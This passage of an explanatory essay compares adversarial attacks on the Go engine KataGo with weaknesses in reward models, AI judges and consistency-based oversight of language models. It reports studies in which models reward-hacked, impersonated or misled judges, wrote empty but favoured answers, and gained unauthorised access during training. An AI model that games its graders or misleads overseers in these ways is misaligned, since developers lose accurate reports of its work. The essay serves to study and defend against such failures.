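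These rates are averages, and a blind spot doesn't affect everyone equally. Suppose 10,000 of the billion daily requests concern a rare drug in patients with a particular kidney disease, and the model gets the dose wrong in one in ten of them. Those thousand daily failures are only one in a million requests overall. A tester who suspected this combination could expose the problem with 100 questions about it, while a random sample of 10,000 requests would probably include none. Guided search had a similar advantage over random sampling in the chess consistency tests.

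### Failures that nobody recognises

A thousand failures a day may produce very few complaints. If one in a hundred affected users notices the error, and one in a hundred of those reports it, the developer gets one report every ten days. If the developer also gets 10,000 complaints a day about everything else, that report would be among about 100,000 others. It would look like an isolated mistake until several more arrived and someone connected them.

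Users noticed the ring exploit as soon as someone tried it, because KataGo lost to a weaker player. But people also use KataGo to judge positions without playing them out. If a commentator had used it to evaluate a threatened ring in an unfinished game, KataGo would have given the ring's owner a more than 99 per cent chance of winning, and the commentator would probably have repeated this to the audience. Such an error could recur for years without anyone noticing. Advice from a language model is usually more like this kind of evaluation than a finished game, because the user acts on the answer and never learns what would have happened otherwise.

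Respect for a system makes its blind spots harder to notice. A Go professional who assumes that an engine has a reply ready will not test whether it does, and a junior doctor may feel the same about a model that has been right hundreds of times. Each correct answer gives users more reason to trust the next one without checking it. That is sensible for most answers, but it means that people are least likely to catch the rare errors of a very reliable system.

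Users may notice a deployed language model's failure when it is blatant, as they did in one well-documented case. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. According to OpenAI, its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the change, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. After the release, users posted examples of absurd praise, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days.

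Ordinary use revealed a failure that testing had missed. However, this failure was common, and the praise was obviously absurd. It would be much harder to notice a model that was slightly too ready to agree with one kind of mistaken self-diagnosis. The trial users' favorable reactions had also been misleading, because people often like being agreed with. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a model's answers are right.

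### Whether friendly use makes blind spots harmless

Some people would conclude that a blind spot matters little if only an adversary can reach it. Go is good evidence for this view. KataGo misjudged rings for years, yet hardly anyone was worse off. Professionals learned a great deal from it, and an earlier repair would have changed almost no results. Developers heard about and fixed the errors that ordinary players did meet. On this view, public use is a sensible test because it finds failures roughly in proportion to how often they affect people, and developers can spend their effort accordingly.

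This is convincing when users can see the failures, each failure does little damage, and people keep using the system in much the same way. The last condition stopped holding in Go at the end of 2022, when researchers published the attack and other players soon began using it. One of them, who posts on Bilibili, apparently beat several versions of KataGo after giving it nine free stones. The engine was no worse than before, but players now knew about a weakness in it.

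Copying of this kind can happen without anyone intending to attack the model. Suppose a model screens grant applications and scores them too highly when they contain a certain odd phrase. At first the phrase appears in one application in a million. Applicants who happen to use it do well, and others imitate them without knowing why it works. If its use doubled every week, it would appear in about one application in a thousand after ten weeks. Training against an AI judge can have a similar effect.

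Circumstances can also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Gleave and colleagues warn that the conditions in which people use a system will inevitably differ from those in which it was trained. On two weekends, for example, the Generals.io ladder ran optional map features, lookouts and tunnels, that aren't part of the base game. A new law, a new drug or a change in how people write could likewise change the conditions for a language model and make a rare kind of request common overnight. Most such changes will miss the model's blind spots because no one is using them to target those weaknesses. They are therefore much less dangerous than an opponent who targets the blind spots, but a widely used system will go through a great many of them.

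Which side is right therefore depends on the use. It was reasonable to wait for complaints about a Go engine that people study with. It would be much less reasonable for a system that recommends drug doses, where a single error can be serious and the patient may never find out. Developers can't find such errors just by checking a random sample of the model's answers. Finding a one-in-a-million failure would take about three million checks, or 500,000 hours of an expert's time at ten minutes each. Developers have to choose which answers to check, so they need some idea of where the model is likely to be wrong.

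## Experiments on reward models and AI judges

Language model training most resembles the adversarial attacks in Go when a reward model or AI judge scores the model's answers. The evaluator often stays fixed, as KataGo did while its adversary trained, and the language model produces many answers and shifts towards the ones that score well.

Many plans for keeping AI systems aligned with their users' goals rely on a helper model that scores the main one. This worries Gleave and colleagues, who propose research on "fault-tolerant" methods, which would have to work even when the helper makes mistakes.

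### KataGo as an evaluator

KataGo's value network is itself an evaluator, and in the ring games it typically gave KataGo a more than 99 per cent chance of winning until shortly before the capture. Wang and colleagues also recorded the adversary's estimates, which were less confident and changed much more slowly. The adversary is the weaker player, but its network probably evaluated these positions more accurately.

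The Go attack differs from AI training in where the reward comes from. The adversary earned its reward by winning the game, and KataGo's high estimate of its own chances helped only because it left KataGo with no reason to defend. In AI training, the evaluator's estimate is the reward. Go would be comparable if every game stopped at move 150 and the win went to whichever side KataGo's network favoured. A player trained under this rule would gain by building large rings, even ones about to be captured, because the game would end before the capture revealed the mistake. In a full game of Go, the result eventually corrects KataGo's estimate, but training with a reward model often has no such check.

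Another difference makes AI training safer. A language model can often raise its score by getting better at the task, whereas the adversary had no realistic hope of beating KataGo through good play. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that shows this, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The researchers told a model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems, then rewarded it whenever an AI judge accepted an answer. The model learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, probably because this was the easier way to satisfy the judge. It started to exploit the judge's errors only later. So exploitation seems most likely once improving at the task has become difficult.

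### How over-optimisation works

A reward model learns from one set of answers, and training then moves the language model towards different ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model that predicts accurately on the first set may not do so on the second. If training continues long enough, its scores can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

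Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which responses the large model would score higher. Then they optimised language models against the smaller reward models, using their scores as a proxy for true quality.

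To measure how far a language model had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y from the new model

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving the answer *y*, and π(y) is the new model's. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the new model more often gives answers that the original seldom gave. Gao and colleagues used its square root, *d*.

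The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. This gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The true quality of the chosen answer followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors reverse it. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights, the best fit was

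R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to *d* in both cases. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed that it also fit values up to 60,000.

Two kinds of error contribute to this pattern. The first is random noise. If an answer's score is its true quality plus noise, the highest-scoring answer is likely to be one whose noise happened to be high. When quality and noise vary equally, only half of the apparent gain is real. But true quality still rises with the score, so noise can't explain the decline. The decline requires a second kind of error, in which the reward model becomes less reliable on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the extra length stops helping. This error is much more like KataGo's trouble with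 rings than random noise is.

This example uses best-of-*n* with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the proxy score is 1.2 times *d*. These values are invented, but the curve has the fitted form. Scores are in standard deviations of true quality, and the original model's average score is zero.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
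| 4 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.80 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.80 | 0.00 |

True quality peaks when *d* equals α/(2β), which here is 2, or about 150 answers. As the number of answers grows from 1,000 to 60,000, the proxy score rises by 30 per cent and true quality falls by 30 per cent. A developer who saw only the proxy score would think the system was still improving. With 24 million answers, the one the reward model scores highest is no better than one picked at random.

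Larger reward models postponed the decline. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, but β fell. If α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a divergence of 7.4 to 20, and the best achievable quality rises by about a third. The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model.

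Methods that train directly on people's comparisons have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality can't exceed

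σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality between answers, *K* is the permitted divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. When the data are the limit, the gain grows roughly as √log M. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and the best quality they could reach followed the predicted curve closely. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. The formula also gives developers a rule for when to stop, because the divergence they allow should grow no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. But the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model, so the rule still needs testing in practice.

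### Larger judges and judges that reason

Today's AI judges are far more capable than the reward models of 2022, and many write out their reasoning before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes them harder to exploit. They trained judges with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters to imitate a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, then used these judges to train three language models.

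When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, every language model eventually exploited them. Most reached the highest possible score from their own judge while their scores from the stronger judge fell. Larger judges delayed this decline and raised the peak before it, much as in the 2022 experiments.

Judges that reasoned first could also be fooled, although they seemed to solve the problem because the stronger judge's scores kept rising too. One of the language models had learned to mislead both judges without doing what the user asked, and it did so in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected. The stronger judge still missed this behaviour after the researchers added warnings about it to the judge's instructions. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent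 of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The other two language models did much less well on the benchmark, so this kind of transfer isn't automatic. It is still one of the closest parallels to Go, where an attack first used against one engine worked against others.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference between the judges. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the stronger judge, the best non-reasoning judge scored about 88 and the best reasoning judge about 89. Like an engine's match record, an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to the flaws that a model trained against it will exploit.

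Training can exploit ordinary errors in a judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using judges that were given each solution but not the correct answer. One 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The models mostly learned to produce more of the plausible mistakes that their judges had missed from the start, unlike KataGo's adversary, which reached positions that almost never arise in normal play.

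The table shows results for the smaller model (half a billion parameters) after 150 training steps with three judges from the same family.

| Judge's parameters | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The models quickly began to exploit the judges. Across all pairings of model and judge, the judge was passing 30 per cent of the wrong answers, on top of those it had passed at the start, after about 13 to 49 steps. Each step used 64 attempts, so this took roughly 800 to 3,100 attempts, compared with the Go adversary's million games. The judges were small and far from superhuman, which probably explains much of the difference.

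Within a model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. But judges of similar size from different families varied widely in how easily they were fooled, so size alone is a poor guide. Wang also asked whether exploitation depends on the judge's accuracy or on how much more capable it is than the model in training. Accuracy seemed to matter more, but twelve pairings were too few to settle the question.

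In a control experiment that used the correct answers as the reward, the larger of the two models improved by about five percentage points, so the judges' errors caused its lack of progress when they supplied the reward. The smaller model showed no clear improvement even with correct rewards, so its accuracy might have stayed flat with a perfect judge, but that wouldn't explain a fall to 9 per cent.

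*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an even wider gap between score and quality in a small legal-reasoning experiment. Training pushed the proxy score to nearly 0.99 out of 1, yet almost all of the model's answers to 84 test questions were wrong. The model had learned to write long passages full of citations and jargon without committing to an answer. Its accuracy on the few questions it did answer had not fallen, so it may have kept its legal ability.

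An optimiser can exploit a judge without changing a model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an AI agent that could only rewrite another model's instructions raised that model's pass rate for reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adding empty phrases that the judge favoured. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that strong judges even passed answers with no content, and that retraining cut such passes to almost zero.

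These results support the comparison with Go, but they don't confirm a prediction from it, because researchers had seen models exploit their evaluators years before anyone trained an adversary against KataGo. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand from 2017 that learned from human ratings and only appeared to grasp a ball. Unlike the judge experiments, the Go experiments tested an evaluator that is clearly superhuman in ordinary use.

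### Reward hacking in frontier training

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, and it can happen without anyone planning it. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the researchers who saw it. They argue that the same trial and error produces both discoveries and exploits. Trial and error led AlphaGo to move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, a move that some Go players first took for an operator's mistake. It also led a video-game agent to seek out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to appear successful. They conclude that large models trained on internet text haven't solved the problem and can make it worse. Because they chose the cases for being surprising, the collection doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

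AI companies now publish some rates, but these mix two different problems. A learned grader may misjudge an answer, as KataGo misjudged rings. Or a task's automatic tests may work exactly as written but fail to cover what the developer wanted, so the model can pass them without solving the task. The second problem is more like a theorem badly translated into Lean, where the checker correctly verifies a proof of the wrong statement.

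Most of the published figures concern the second kind. In April 2026, Anthropic released a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. It includes tests on tasks with no honest solution, so that any apparent success is a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on the card, gives these hacking rates:

| Impossible task | Instructions | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
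|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Ordinary | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding | Warning against hacking | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's screen and controls | Ordinary | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and controls | Warning against hacking | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The newer model hacked less on every test, but a fifth of its coding attempts were hacks even after a warning. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. *Section 4a*, from the same set of notes, reports a much lower rate during training, when Anthropic's monitoring flagged the model in about 0.2 per cent of episodes for gaining access it wasn't supposed to have or recovering hidden information. That would still be 2,000 cases in a million episodes, and training would reinforce any that raised the score.

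Later in 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. Such repairs work well for faulty tests, which developers can read and correct, but developers can't inspect a learned grader for mistakes in the same way.

Kenton and colleagues provide the best measurement of a learned grader by a frontier laboratory. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a weaker judge with frozen weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and used the correct answers only to track progress. Accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. By 60 per cent of the way through training, nearly all solutions included commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000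 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model had found answers that made the judge check less carefully, much as the Go adversary found positions that KataGo left undefended because it rated them as safe.

Models may also be starting to look for such answers deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning could be harmless, but a model that understands its grader could also find the grader's weaknesses in far fewer attempts than trial and error would need. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to miss this case.

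### Updating and combining evaluators

Unlike the frozen KataGo, an evaluator can change while the other model trains. If developers split the training into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula of Gao and colleagues for reinforcement learning becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

If α is 1, β is 0.5 and *d* is 6, final quality is 0.6 with one reward model, 2.7 with two and 4.8 with four. Each doubling adds the same amount, so each extra reward model adds less than the one before. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model is as reliable in its own stage as the first was. It also cannot hold if the stages are too short. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing gains.

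Retraining can remove a known weakness, as it did for content-free answers. Zhao and colleagues kept their test answers out of the retraining data, so the improvement wasn't just memorisation. But a fixed list of bad answers is a much easier test than a new attacker, and new adversaries beat KataGo's repaired networks. A more ambitious approach is to update the reward model continuously. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to overrate apologies, and proposes letting the reward model use the language model's internal states so that it adapts as the language model changes.

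Combining evaluators helps when they make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Taking several votes from one judge is less useful, because this averages out random errors but not consistent ones. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes for each answer, and their model still exploited the judge. Zhao and colleagues also found that majority voting wasn't a reliable defence against content-free answers.

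Liu and colleagues also tried giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a marking guide for each task, written by the stronger judge. The guides improved its agreement with the stronger judge, but the language model still learned to exploit the guided judge. More reasoning time led to higher scores from the stronger judge, but those scores were misleading.

Tools are the most dependable remedy where they apply. When Kenton and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that compared answers with the correct ones, peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 77.3 per cent. Developers who already have the correct answers don't need a judge, but for other tasks a program may be able to check part of the work, such as whether a quotation appears in its source, so that the judge has fewer chances to make a mistake.

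### Staying close to the original model

Developers can also limit how far a model moves from its starting point during training. Nothing kept the Go adversary close to ordinary play, and it might never have found the ring attack under such a limit. These limits are one of the stronger reasons to expect AI training to be safer than the contest with KataGo.

The usual method is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the divergence grows. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early and didn't improve the quality available at a given divergence. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent exploitation of their non-reasoning judges. Stopping early is still valuable, since a developer who stopped at 150 answers in the worked example would get the best possible result. But it is hard to know when to stop without a measure of true quality.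 Developers could get one by having people carefully check a small sample of answers throughout training, if people can judge the task.

### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues tried to make accuracy depend less on when training stops. In their debate method, the model solves a problem, a second copy criticises the solution, and the judge reads both. The critic's reward is one minus the solver's, so the critic gains by exposing errors that the judge would have missed. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, which closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the ordinary judge and the program with the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak.

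Debate also partly made up for a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its assessments to 50 words, the model exploited it faster. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy nearly back to the level debate had reached with the normal judge.

But the critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing longer criticisms, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left an honest critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. With the weakened judge, critics often bluffed by inventing quotations. When the researchers rewarded a critic only for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved slowly, although a separate test showed that it could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. The solver and critic also share the same weights,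 so the critic may overlook some of the solver's mistakes for the same reason that neither copy of KataGo attacked the other's rings.

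## Consistency and shared errors in the oversight of language models

An overseer who can't check a language model's answers can look for contradictions among them or compare them with a different model's answers. The engine studies support looking for contradictions, because contradictory evaluations exposed errors in chess engines that no human can beat. The studies also cast doubt on comparing models, because Go engines from different teams misjudged the same rings of stones.

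### Contradictory forecasts and verdicts

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues also applied the consistency checks they had used in chess to forecasting and law. They wrote 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 variants, and put them to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100 per cent, and rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast. Predictions of the men's 100-metre record should never rise from one year to a later one. The fourth check was Bayes' rule:

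P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A)

Both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. Suppose a model gives a 40 per cent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates (A) and a 30 per cent chance that the government will fall (B). It also gives B a 60 per cent chance if A happens, and A a 50 per cent chance if B happens. The chance of both is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 per cent by one calculation and 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 per cent by the other, so at least one of the four forecasts is wrong. Fluri and colleagues scored the violation as the square root of the difference between the two results, here √0.09 = 0.3, and counted any score above 0.2 as a strong violation.

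The table shows how often each model committed a strong violation. The last column gives GPT-4's rate when the team told it to write out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
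| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The rates for Bayes' rule overstate the inconsistency, because the square root turns a gap of four percentage points into a strong violation. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on the rewording check. The new instruction nearly eliminated the negation errors, but violations of the other two checks rose. Each rise amounts to about five questions and could be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement extended to those checks.

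The team also had GPT-3.5 decide bail for 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records, then altered each record to make it clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5 per cent), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. That rate is fairly low, probably because the records contained only a few facts and a simple rule could decide the cases.

Another test used a classifier that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. The team reworded one fact in each of 500 cases without changing its meaning. Rewording a randomly chosen fact flipped the verdict only in cases where the classifier had given a probability close to 50 per cent, but rewording the fact the classifier weighted most flipped half of its findings of no violation. Random testing alone would have greatly overstated the classifier's stability.

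### Whether newer models contradict themselves less

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the forecasting tests to ten checks and scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning, a trader can sell it a bet on each party, priced at 60 cents and paying $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

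Forecasts of 50 and 60 per cent for an event and its opposite score about 0.01 on their scale, which they counted as a failure. Forecasts of 89 and 1 per cent also miss the correct total by ten points but score nearly six times as high, because the scale is stricter near 0 and 100 per cent. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58 per cent of the negation checks on questions from prediction markets.

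Simple contradictions seem to have become rarer since then. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two basic checks of forecasts for the same event. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found that seven current models almost always gave probabilities that added up correctly, then tested a harder rule, the law of total probability.

One of Potash's questions asks whether a factory will close, given conflicting reports from sources that may be careful or careless. One source has a 25.8 per cent chance of being careful. Closure is 11.4 per cent likely if it is careful and 37.4 per cent likely if it is careless, so the overall chance must be

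0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, these answers differed by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging several answers wouldn't remove them. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help, since DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 40 times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol and was no more consistent.

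Potash's prompts contained all the evidence a model needed, but contradictions can be much larger when a model has to find its own. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had GPT-5.1 research each question separately on the web. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100 per cent by about 22 percentage points (the square root of the average squared error). For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the difference was about 47 points. Averaging ten runs cut the squared error by 76 per cent for opposites but by only 21 per cent for the larger sets, so most of the error in the larger sets wasn't random noise.

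Language models have therefore become more consistent on simple questions that include the relevant evidence. It is harder to say how much more consistent they have become in open-ended research, because these studies used different questions and thresholds, and GPT-5.1 is now a year old.

### Consistent but wrong

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question passes several consistency checks, much as a chess program that calls every position a draw would. More checks would catch this forecaster, but no number of checks can catch every error.

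*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains the limit of consistency tests with a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A set of forecasts obeys the laws of probability if and only if no combination of bets against it is certain to profit. A computer can search for the best such combination, which tests for every possible contradiction at once. If the search finds no such combination, no other test of logical consistency will find a contradiction in the same forecasts, but the beliefs behind them could still be terrible.

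Consistency nevertheless helps predict accuracy. Within every model Potash tested, answers with large contradictions were on average two to five times as far from the truth as consistent ones, though the two best models had only six such answers between them. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters with one another and found that some consistency checks were much more informative than others. Consistency on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.92 with later accuracy, depending on the questions and the scoring. For negation, the correlation ranged from −0.36 to 0.67. Some of this relationship exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

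These results make contradictions a good way to choose which answers to examine first.

### Training a model to pass the checks

Developers can train a model to be consistent, but a contradiction doesn't show which answer should change. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. The second chance can't be higher than the first. The smallest adjustment that fixes this sets both to 45 per cent. That improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50 and 40 per cent, but if they are 40 and 30 per cent, it changes a first forecast that was already correct.

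Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to settle such conflicts by reading GPT-5.1's forecasts for a group of related questions and the reasoning behind them. They rewarded it for accuracy on questions with known outcomes, consistency, and staying close to the original forecasts. They then tested it on later questions and compared it with several alternatives. The table shows the change in the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, and in contradictions among sets of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 100 per cent.

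| Method | Forecasting error | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

Rewarding consistency made the forecasts agree better but did not measurably improve their accuracy. The gain in accuracy depended on the reasoning. Training on outcomes also removed about half of the contradictions without targeting them. Andrews describes a similar result from 2025, when Chandak and colleagues trained a forecaster only on outcomes and it contradicted itself less often.

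Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to satisfy one or two of their consistency checks. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but not reliably on others, and they didn't reliably become more accurate.

Training can also make errors harder to detect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to judge whether a claim is true. It paired each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A probe that accepts both claims contradicts itself, but a probe that accepts the first and rejects the second is consistent even though it is wrong about both.

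The team trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which discouraged contradictions. On three of the four datasets, when two probes accepted the same false claim, both had also rejected the true one in 23 to 73 per cent of cases. For the models' own yes-or-no answers, the figure was at most 5 per cent, partly because the models said yes too often. The probes were more accurate overall, but checking for contradictions revealed a smaller share of their remaining errors. A developer who trains on some checks should therefore keep others back for testing, just as a repaired Go engine should be tested against new attacks as well as the old one.

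### Whether language models share one another's errors

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so they may make the same mistakes, as Go engines trained in similar ways do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, while picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when their developers and architectures differed.

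Some of this agreement may be harmless. Certain wrong options are more plausible than others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, every model that answers correctly will be marked wrong in the same way.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that allows for the agreement we would expect from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

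Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would give the same answer to a fraction 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 0.65 of the questions. If they actually agree on 0.75, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.28. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option. Among 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers. Changing the architecture may not be enough to reverse this trend, according to a preliminary analysis.

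Similarity between models also affects how they grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71 per cent of answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama had scored 51 per cent.

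Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. In their setup, a judge marked an answer right if it matched the judge's own, so a model got no credit for solving a question the judge got wrong. Using a weaker judge to oversee a superhuman model could cause the same problem.

A panel of judges is less independent than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they supply the equivalent of

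k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to about 2.2. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items and its best single member on 71.8 per cent. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2 to 77.7 per cent. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, often on ambiguous items, so some of the "errors" were probably reasonable disagreements.

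Language models also share errors on questions of law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

Choosing overseers from different companies helps less than one might hope, and Gorbett and colleagues show why. If two overseers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both will accept the same false claim at a rate of

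p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two overseers each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent, whereas halving each overseer's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2 per cent. In experiments with 15 open-weight models, pairing probes from different model families reduced the correlation by about 0.1 for one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. For another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

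Language models do share errors, including across companies, but most of these are ordinary mistakes on exam-style questions and may not be as systematic as the ring weakness. They also don't show that a trick discovered against one model will work on another. The language model that learned to mislead one AI judge and then fooled others is closer evidence that tricks can transfer.

### What an overseer should do

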